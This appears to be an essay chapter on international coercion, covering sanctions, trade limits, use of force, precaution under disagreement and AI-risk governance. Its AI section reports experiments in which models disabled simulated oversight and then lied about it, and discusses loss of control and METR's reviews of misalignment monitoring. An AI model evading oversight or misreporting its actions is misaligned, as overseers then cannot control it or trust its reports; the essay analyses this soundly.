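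States that contribute to a danger should not all be barred from enforcing a rule against it. In climate policy, a blanket bar could exclude almost every country whose market is large enough for its tariffs to matter. A large emitter can recover much of its standing by first cutting its own emissions, accepting the same inspections and penalties, and helping poorer countries with the cost. The three powers with virus laboratories could do the same by closing them, or at least by admitting the inspectors they want to send to the twelfth.

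## Exclusion, sanctions and force: the forms of pressure and their record

Even if the neighbours have closed their own laboratories and set up a treaty body fit to judge the twelfth country's, they still have to decide what to do to that country. They could refuse to sell it equipment, which barely counts as coercion. They could also tax its exports, freeze its officials' bank accounts or bomb the laboratories, which would be an act of war.

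### Threats and offers

A proposal is a threat if refusing it will leave the target worse off than some baseline, and an offer if refusing it will not. The baseline can be hard to choose. Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) imagines a man who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with what would otherwise have happened, but a threat compared with what the man owes the slave. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used the one the target would prefer. Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book also called *Coercion*, argued that the baseline should be what others owe the target.

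Suppose the government with the laboratories earns 20 a year from trade with the treaty's members and values the laboratories at 5. The members announce that they will stop trading unless it closes the laboratories. By the first baseline this is a threat, because the government would otherwise have kept its 20. By the second, it depends on what the members have promised. If they never agreed to trade, they are offering 20 a year in return for closure, but if they guaranteed access to their markets under World Trade Organization rules, they are threatening to take away something they owe.

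The second baseline is the better guide to whether pressure wrongs anyone. Under the first, a country that had sold weapons to a dictator for years would be threatening him if it made further sales conditional on reform. But the second baseline requires a prior view of what states owe one another, so calling a measure a threat cannot settle a dispute about those duties. The second baseline can also change who counts as making the threat. If the neighbours have a right not to face a deadly virus, a government that demands 6 to close its laboratories is threatening them.

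Stilz counts economic sanctions as interference, but not persuasion or mutually beneficial offers, which leave the target a reasonable alternative. But this does not clearly separate offers from sanctions. Most countries could easily bear the cost of a 1 percent tariff, while a poor country may be unable to refuse an offer of vaccines from the only supplier.

### How much justification each measure needs

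| Measure | Compared with what would have happened | Compared with what others owe the target | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a club | No loss if the target was never inside | No loss, unless it had a right to the benefit | Fair terms of entry |
| Refusing to trade | A loss if trade was under way | A loss only if others promised the trade or people need it to live | A link to the danger, or an unpaid share |
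| Tariff | Lower export earnings | A loss where trade agreements cap tariffs | An unpaid share or harmful conduct, and a rate in proportion |
| Asset freeze | Loss of the use of property | A loss of what the target already owns | Evidence of serious wrongdoing, and a hearing |
| Strike | Death and destruction | A violation of rights, unless the target is liable | Grave danger and no milder way to prevent it |

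The order holds only for measures of similar size. One customer who stops buying does little damage, but if every supplier of insulin stops selling, people die. A complete embargo therefore needs a stronger justification than a small tariff, even though refusing to trade usually needs less justification than imposing a tariff. Refusing to sell advanced chips, which some proposals for AI agreements rely on, is among the measures that need the least justification if the buyer was not promised a supply. An asset freeze takes property, but unlike an embargo it can target only the officials responsible.

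International law draws a similar line. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice condemned American military action but found that the American trade embargo did not breach the customary ban on intervening in another state's affairs. Lawyers call such lawful but unfriendly acts *retorsion*. A measure that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a trade treaty, may be lawful as a *countermeasure*, but only against a state that has already broken the law. Declining to join a treaty breaks no law, but a government that lets its laboratories endanger neighbouring states may have violated its duty to prevent harm.

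### The ozone treaty's limits on trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. Its members stopped importing the first group of controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting those chemicals to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-parties of certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans. They considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as some electronics, but decided this was not feasible.

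A state could avoid the Montreal Protocol's trade ban without ratifying the treaty. Article 4 let members treat a non-party like a party if their meeting found that it was following the same controls. The ban therefore gave governments a reason to stop damaging the ozone layer without compelling them to join.

In September 2009 East Timor ratified the Montreal Protocol and its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, which became the first UN treaties that every state had joined. Barrett gives much of the credit to the protocol's limits on trade with non-members. Once most countries had joined, a country that stayed out stood to lose both its suppliers and its customers. Members seldom had to carry out this threat, but they had their own reason to do so, because the trade ban kept production from moving abroad.

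But the members also made generous offers to developing countries, giving them an extra ten years to comply and agreeing in 1990 on a fund that has since paid out billions of dollars towards the cost of switching. China and India joined only after that. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. Nobody can say how many states would have joined because of the trade limits alone. A treaty on coal or computing would also require much more than a change of refrigerant.

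### Closing a fishery

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 covers fish that cross between national waters and the high seas or migrate long distances. Regional bodies set catch limits for many of these stocks. Under Article 8, only states that join the relevant body, or agree to apply its conservation measures, may fish the stocks it manages. A state outside the body still has a duty to cooperate under Article 17.

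Any state could once fish the high seas, but the law of the sea had already made that freedom subject to a duty to conserve fish together with other states. States had no right to catch as much as they liked while others cut back, so this restriction did not take one away. The agreement also opens the regional bodies to any state with a "real interest" in the fishery. In practice, earlier members may have already divided up nearly the whole catch, and a newcomer can then fairly complain about the terms.

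The agreement is a treaty, so Article 8 binds only the states that have ratified it, and China has not. Ships can also register in a country that has accepted no limits. Regional bodies have used trade restrictions against these fleets. In 1996 the commission that manages Atlantic tuna told its members to ban imports of bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose ships were undermining its rules. Panama joined the commission in 1998, and the members then lifted the ban. The penalty closely matched the offence, because members were refusing to buy fish caught in breach of the commission's limits.

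### Climate clubs and carbon tariffs

Countries that refuse to cut emissions can't be excluded from the benefits of a stable climate, so the economist William Nordhaus proposed penalizing them through trade. *Climate Clubs* (2015) describes a group of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus's model divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club held together. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a ton, joining cost so much that even a 10 percent tariff could not sustain a broad club.

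The size of the penalty also matters morally, as the ten-state example shows. The free rider loses 2 by joining, and the objector loses 2.8. A penalty of 2.5 would bring in the free rider but leave the objector outside, where it would still have to pay. A penalty of 3 would force both to join, and the objector would end up worse off than with no scheme. Members therefore have a reason to set the penalty low if they want to enforce a duty of fair play, and high if they want every state to join.

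Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Achim Hagen and Jan Schneider dropped this assumption in *Trade Sanctions and the Stability of Climate Coalitions* (2021) and found that retaliation can undermine a small coalition, so a club may need to be large before its tariffs help it grow. Nordhaus's uniform tariff would also hit exporters who pollute very little, and it would break existing trade rules, which he wanted governments to amend. Governments have not tried his version, and the Climate Club that the G7 countries proposed in 2022 imposes no tariffs.

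The European Union's carbon border charge is more modest. It took full legal effect on 1 January 2026 for imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, and importers begin buying certificates in 2027 to cover their 2026 imports. The charge follows the price European producers pay for emission permits, minus any carbon price the foreign producer has already paid. Importers receive a deduction to match the free permits that European factories still get, which the EU will withdraw by 2034. After that, the charge on a tonne of steel that released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide would be €160 at a permit price of €80, or €100 if the producer had paid €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home.

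Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, this charge depends on the product, not on what the exporting country has signed. A foreign steelmaker earns less than before, but Europe never owed it an advantage over competitors who pay for their pollution. The charge is harder to justify when it falls on poor countries, because the EU neither exempts countries for being poor nor sets the revenue aside for poor exporters. It therefore imposes the cost without the help that, on Stilz's view, would make a refusal unreasonable. India has objected strongly to the charge, and Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in 2025.

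An earlier trade dispute suggests when such a measure is acceptable. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as American law required. In 1998 the trade organisation's appeal judges accepted the aim but ruled against the ban, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries and had required exporters to adopt essentially its own programme. The United States then accepted other methods that worked equally well and made a real effort to negotiate, and in 2001 the judges upheld the revised ban.

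### Threatening the states that cooperate

Powerful countries can use the same tools to stop others from providing a global public good. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan to limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) recounts that the United States had already left the meeting and warned of "reciprocal measures". By October the United States was considering port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions against countries that sponsored the plan.

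Washington thought the plan was a tax that American consumers had not accepted, which would make the United States an objector rather than a free rider. That is a good reason to vote no, to lodge a formal objection, and perhaps to compensate American shippers, but it does not justify punishing Vanuatu or Brazil for voting yes. States owe one another the freedom to vote as they judge best, so by that baseline the pressure was plainly a threat. Delegates from many developing countries called it "bullying", according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*.

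On 17 October 2025 Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the final decision for a year. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) reports that 57 countries voted for the motion, 49 voted against, and 21 abstained. China, India and Panama had supported the plan in April but voted to delay it. Japan, Greece and Cyprus had also supported it but abstained. If four of the 57 had voted against the motion, it would have failed.

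The American threats probably changed some of those votes, but nobody has shown how many. China, which can resist port fees better than most countries, also changed sides. Supporters also had reason to fear that a win would not last. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* points out that states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing.

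The delay led to a weaker plan. The members met again in London in the first week of December 2026 but did not reconvene the adjourned session. Most of them still backed the core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), but a handful of countries held out. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a result could complicate the later work of writing regulations and checking compliance (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

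The members instead approved an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. It would take effect in 2029 at the earliest. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline leaves the emission targets blank and adds an option for shipping companies to invest in clean projects instead of paying into a common fund. The option is based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Companies could earn a return on these investments, so a company might profit from missing its target. Tuvalu's foreign minister has said that island states are willing to pursue the matter elsewhere, for example at the International Court of Justice.

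The IMO's rules allowed a majority to adopt the plan without unanimity, but a determined minority with a large market stopped it. This case complicates Guzman's complaint about consent, because majority voting helps to overcome a holdout only if the majority can withstand the holdout's pressure.

### Orders from the Security Council

The Security Council can order all UN members to act, whereas other bodies mostly have to bargain. Resolution 1373, on terrorist financing, drew an impressive response on paper. By 2003, all 191 members had submitted at least one report on what they were doing to implement it.

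The Council went further in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which it also adopted unanimously. The resolution requires every state, including those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to outlaw efforts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard the relevant materials and to control their export. Pakistan, which is outside the treaty, sat on the Council at the time and voted in favour. It could do so comfortably because the resolution does not restrict states' own arsenals. Many governments have since passed the required laws, but poorer ones often lack the staff to enforce them, and the Council has extended its monitoring committee until 2032.

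In these two resolutions, the Council asked states to suppress groups that most governments already feared, which fits Helfer's view that binding rules work best when each state would comply if the others did. The resolutions provide little evidence about whether the Council could make a state give up something it badly wants.

Even a body with undoubted authority to impose sanctions must use it carefully. In 2001 a UN Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of suspected terrorist financiers, and states froze his assets without giving him a hearing or showing him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European freeze because it violated his rights. The Council then appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases, and Kadi was removed from the list in 2012.

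### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions succeed comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues. Its third edition (2007) covers 204 cases between 1914 and 2000. The book scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target gave way and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores and counts a result of 9 or more as a success. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 34 percent of all cases, in about half of those that sought a modest change, and in under a third of those that sought to replace a government.

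Robert Pape thought the book counted far too many successes. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition, which covered 115 cases. He argued that force had settled 18 of them, the target never conceded in 8, 6 were ordinary trade disputes, and 3 were too unclear to judge. That left 5 successes, or about 4 percent of all cases. Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the book, replied that sanctions can contribute to a result without achieving it alone. Much of the gap between 34 and 4 percent therefore comes from what each side counts as a sanction and as a success.

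Both counts may miss the cases where sanctions work best. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that many targets give in to the threat, before anyone imposes sanctions. Suppose members threaten 100 governments and 60 yield. The members then sanction the other 40, and 10 of those give way. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 25 percent, although the policy worked in 70 cases out of 100. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits could be effective in this way and hardly appear in the statistics. But a government that has already ignored the threat is one of the 40, so sanctions are less likely to move it than the 70 percent rate suggests.

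Sanctions that target particular people and goods do less damage to bystanders, but they are not obviously better at changing behaviour. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho found in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016) that UN targeted sanctions changed the target's behaviour only about 10 percent of the time, but limited what it could do in a little over a quarter of cases. That might be enough for the laboratories, because neighbours who cannot persuade the government to close them may still keep it from buying the machines it needs.

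Broad sanctions can kill people. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot, 2025) uses data from 152 countries to estimate that unilateral sanctions are associated with about 564,000 deaths a year. It finds no statistical evidence of a similar effect for UN sanctions. Governments tend to sanction countries already in trouble, so it is hard to tell how many of these deaths the sanctions caused, despite the study's adjustments. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, an embargo to collect inspectors' wages would still be indefensible.

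### The law on force

The UN Charter is much stricter about force. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, sets out the rules. Article 2(4) prohibits using or threatening force against another state. The two exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises under Article 42 and necessary and proportionate self-defence against an armed attack under Article 51. Lawyers who accept self-defence before an attack has begun generally require the attack to be imminent, so a hostile government's growing capability is not enough.

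Article 51 of the UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Refusing to sign a treaty is not an armed attack, and on an ordinary reading neither is an accidental leak from a laboratory. A neighbour that bombed the laboratory the day before a leak might therefore save many lives and still break the law. The moral case for defensive force is different because it depends on the danger to the victims.

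Under the UN Charter, states that want to use force against a danger are meant to go to the Security Council. But as Guzman notes, the Council can authorise force but cannot order any state to use it. A veto can block even the authorisation, however real the danger. A looser rule would also be risky, because governments can be wrong about a danger, as the United States and Britain were about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

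### Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel said Iraq meant to use it to make nuclear weapons and called the raid self-defence. Twelve days later the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Resolution 487 called it a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, recognised Iraq's right to redress, and asked Israel to open its own nuclear sites to international inspectors. The Council imposed no penalty, and Israel did not open the sites.

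Israel's 1981 raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor but may not have removed the danger of an Iraqi bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapon before the attack, which persuaded Saddam Hussein to fund a much larger secret programme. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. These claims could both be true, because losing the reactor may have delayed Iraq by years and also made it more determined to build a bomb.

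Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, a day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites and described this as collective self-defence of Israel. That claim depends on whether Israel had a right to strike first. American intelligence had concluded that Iran was at least a year from a weapon it could deliver by missile and had not decided to build one, so it is hard to call a nuclear attack imminent.

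President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. By September, the US government itself estimated the setback at probably only "months", according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). The strikes also left the inspectors knowing much less than before. They had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a November 2026 report in which the IAEA said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

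The United States and Israel began a much larger campaign on 28 February 2026, and the first attacks killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. D'Alessandra reports that nearly 2,000 people had died across the region by the end of March, and that Washington variously described the campaign's purpose as protecting Iranian protesters, changing the regime and self-defence. In June the two sides signed a memorandum with broad terms for ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead.

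Five months later, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites. In September, the agency's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the decision. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. This may be an excuse, but the threats make it more believable.

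Iraq and Iran had both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty before they were bombed, so neither was a holdout. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. The Security Council condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries but lifted most of them within a few years. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to let India buy fuel and civilian reactors.

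Membership did not cause the attacks. Israel regarded Iraq and Iran as enemies and is unlikely to have spared them if they had stayed outside the treaty. Iran had also broken promises that India never made. Still, a government deciding whether to accept inspections can see that two members opened sites to inspectors and those sites were later bombed, while three outsiders built arsenals and kept them. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported in September that members of Iran's parliament were seeking the country's withdrawal from the treaty.

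## Coercion when states disagree about the danger

The case for closing the virus laboratories has assumed that each has a 1 percent annual chance of a leak. Suppose the government that runs one of them puts the chance at 0.01 percent. Its scientists are competent and have read the same accident reports as everyone else. If the government is right, its neighbours would be coercing it over a danger one-hundredth as large as they believe.

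### Reasonable disagreement

More evidence may not settle the dispute soon. Suppose the laboratory has run for 30 years without a leak. The chance of such a record was 99.7 percent if the government's estimate is correct and 74 percent if the neighbours' estimate is correct, so the record favours the government only slightly. The neighbours reasonably base their estimate on leaks at older laboratories, and the government reasonably replies that its own laboratory is better built.

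Rawls called the sources of such disputes the *burdens of judgment* in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Evidence can be complex and conflicting, many concepts are vague, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their judgment depends partly on the lives they have led. Careful and honest people can therefore reach different conclusions, which philosophers call *reasonable disagreement*. Rawls thought it unreasonable to use state power to suppress views that others reasonably hold.

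He was thinking mainly of religious and moral outlooks. A country can tolerate its neighbour's religion at no risk to itself, but tolerating its neighbour's mistake about a virus could kill its people. So a sincere estimate of the danger gives neither the government a right to carry on nor its neighbours a right to stop it. A sincere estimate can also be unreasonable. A government that has never investigated its own accidents has little basis for the figure of 0.01 percent.

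### Weak and strong precaution

The *precautionary principle* is meant to guide decisions before the evidence is complete. In its weak form, it means that uncertainty is no excuse for delay. The 1992 Rio Declaration applies this to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version would support asking the government to fit better filters now, but it doesn't determine how much anyone must spend or whether outsiders may use force.

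The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity, as scientists, lawyers and campaigners proposed in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. Under this rule, the laboratory would have to close until the government had shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option, because precautions are risky too. Closing the laboratory might delay a vaccine, and bombing it might release the virus.

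Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. This version could support a pause in dangerous research. It gives much less support to attacking a nuclear-armed country, since that could start a nuclear war, which is also an unacceptable outcome.

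### When the feared loss is everyone

Some people fear that an advanced AI system could kill all 8 billion people on Earth. Suppose a state is considering attacking another country's data centres to stop the training of such a system. The attack is expected to kill 10,000 people and has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that kills 50 million. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 plus 500,000, or 510,000.

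If the attack is certain to prevent the catastrophe, it saves more lives than it takes, on average, when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 510,000 divided by 8 billion, or about 0.0064 percent (1 in 16,000). If the attack works only half the time, the threshold doubles to about 0.013 percent.

The requirement that force be proportionate rules out almost nothing here. Even if the state counts each death it causes as heavily as 100 deaths it prevents, the threshold is 0.64 percent for an attack that is sure to work and carries a 1 percent risk of war. If war were certain, the threshold would be about 0.63 percent with every death counted equally.

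Nobody can measure such small chances for an event that has never happened. A government that cannot tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance cannot know whether the risk is above the threshold, so its decision depends on a guess. The other country could likewise guess that its AI system has a small chance of preventing some other extinction, such as one caused by an engineered virus, and conclude that it is entitled to bomb the attacker's airfields first.

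The calculation should also use the amount by which the attack lowers the chance of catastrophe, not the chance itself. If a third country would train a similar system a year later, the attack may achieve little. It could also make things worse by persuading developers to hurry and to hide their work, much as the raid on Osirak may have strengthened Iraq's determination to build a bomb. An increase of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, more than the attack was expected to cause.

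Ignoring expected deaths would still be foolish. A government with good evidence of a 10 percent chance of extinction would have to seriously consider drastic measures. But when the possible loss is this large, almost any guess at its probability would pass an expected-deaths test, so the test needs to be combined with rules about what counts as evidence.

### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and expanding some of them. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented the case to the Security Council the following February. Much of the evidence about mobile germ-weapon laboratories came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted to lying. Most agencies also believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, although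 specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets.

UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said his remaining work would take months. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded on 20 March.

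American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear weapons programme. In 2005 a presidential commission found that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons. Iraq Body Count, a project that records deaths from news reports and official figures, documented more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths by the end of 2011.

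The agencies had made the opposite mistake before the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors found after the war that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than the agencies had thought. Having underestimated that programme, the agencies were inclined to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. A planner who calculated expected deaths in 2003 would have started from their estimate, and would not have learned from the calculation that the estimate was much too high.

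The case does not show that all pressure is wrong. Iraq readmitted the inspectors only when the United States was threatening war, and their evidence could have prevented the invasion if the governments involved had waited for it.

### Safeguards against error

*The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004), written soon after the invasion of Iraq, proposed a way to hold states accountable for attacking before a threat is imminent. A state that wanted to do this would have to make its case to other states beforehand, and an impartial commission would investigate afterwards. If the commission found the attack unjustified, the attackers would have to pay. If it found the attack justified, the states that had opposed it would share the costs. Similar safeguards could apply to milder forms of coercion.

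One is a *standard of proof*, which sets how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts. The strength of the evidence is separate from the size of the risk. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel with 37 pockets has excellent evidence that a given number has a one in 37 chance of coming up. Someone who guesses that an AI system has a one in 37 chance of ending the world may have almost no evidence for that figure. A standard of proof requires more than a guess about the probability, but it does not require anyone to show that the catastrophe will happen.

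The standard of proof could rise with the harm that a measure does. Reasonable suspicion might be enough to demand information or an inspection. Before cutting off trade, the neighbours might have to show that a serious risk is more likely than not to exist. For an air strike, they might need the "clear and convincing" evidence that the *Trail Smelter* tribunal required. There may be no such evidence of a new kind of danger until it is too late, but a lower standard would permit more attacks on countries that endanger nobody.

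An *independent finding of fact* would keep the accuser from judging its own evidence. The UN inspectors in Iraq came close to providing one, but they had no power to delay the invasion. Independence is also hard to achieve when most experts work for the parties to the dispute, as many AI experts do.

Starting with reversible measures limits the damage if the evidence is wrong. A government can lift an export ban or unfreeze a bank account, but it cannot bring back people killed in an air strike. Still, a measure that looks temporary can have permanent effects, because a country that loses two years in a technological race may never catch up. An expiry date would at least force the states imposing the measure to justify renewing it.

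*Liability for error* would make states pay for being wrong. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission awarded $52.4 billion in compensation, which Iraq finished paying in 2022. No comparable body made the United States or Britain pay for invading Iraq in 2003, though the United States spent tens of billions of dollars on reconstruction. If the danger is extinction and those who opposed coercion turn out to be wrong, nobody will be left to collect compensation from them. And if a country is attacked and no catastrophe follows, it may be impossible to know whether the attack prevented one, so a commission would have to judge the evidence available at the time.

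Mistaken penalties can also discourage cooperation. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models a developer deciding whether to join a system of rules. In its example, membership is worth 0.48, following the rules subtracts 0.20, and a penalty subtracts 1.46. If honest members have a 6 percent chance of being punished by mistake, joining leaves the developer about 0.19 better off. If that chance is above roughly 19 percent, the developer does better by staying out, even if it would have followed every rule. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a state that does not trust the treaty's investigators.

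### What experts know about AI

Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to an agreed account of the evidence on AI. More than 100 experts helped to write it, and 29 countries, including China, nominated advisers to it. The United States did not, although American companies were among the reviewers.

Some dangers of AI are well documented. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In laboratory experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they had done.

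Experts disagree much more about *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. This would require systems that can evade control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that lets them. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result. Others expect that systems will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, but found that relevant abilities were improving. They also found no reliable way to tell when a model has become dangerous enough to require countermeasures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing this risk as a subject for research.

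Estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent. These figures predate the latest models, and being good at research or short-range forecasting may not make someone good at predicting an unprecedented event.

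Discussion does not remove the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues had 22 people from opposite camps examine one another's arguments for weeks. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Even 0.12 percent is about nine times the threshold for an attack that works half the time. If a single attack could remove the whole risk, the sceptics would also have to support it under the expected-deaths test. Few of them would accept that, which is a good reason to doubt the test.

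### What access to a developer can establish

Outsiders might hope to settle such disputes by inspecting the companies that build the systems. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried this with the developer Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version of the report.

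Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

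That review was fairly brief, and more access did not remove the uncertainty. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive private data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic required METR to remove most of the evidence it had found most informative. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

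Anthropic chose to give METR access. A foreign government observing a rival's laboratory from outside would know far less, so it would struggle to meet a demanding standard of proof that a system was dangerous. The developer's own government would struggle almost as much to prove that the system was safe. If a system is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, each more capable model has to be assessed again.

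### Where governments stand

The American government prefers to leave AI safety largely to companies. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

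Xi called for a global system of AI governance in July. That puts China closer to the supporters of an agreement, but such a general call does not show what limits or inspections China would accept. Britain supports international scientific work on AI safety. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the international report that safety for India and other developing countries is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. A government that holds this view may accept that the danger is real and still reject a treaty that locks in richer countries' lead.

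### The case against AI safety treaties

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but refuse binding limits. A nuclear treaty has a clear aim and restricts materials that are scarce and hard to move. An AI treaty would have to define a "safe" or "aligned" system, and people disagree about that even within one country. Inspectors would need deep access to valuable code and data, which companies have been reluctant to give even to friendly governments. Training a powerful system may also become cheap enough for many more countries to do it.

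They doubt that authoritarian governments would join such a treaty, and they expect states to cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. They warn that if the United States accepted limits, its rivals would use the chance to catch up or pull ahead, with disastrous results for American security. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt. They argue that restricting it to a few developers would concentrate power and leave everyone else less prepared, so they would rather strengthen society's defences. Theirs is an informed objection, since both contributed to the international report, one as an adviser and the other as a writer.

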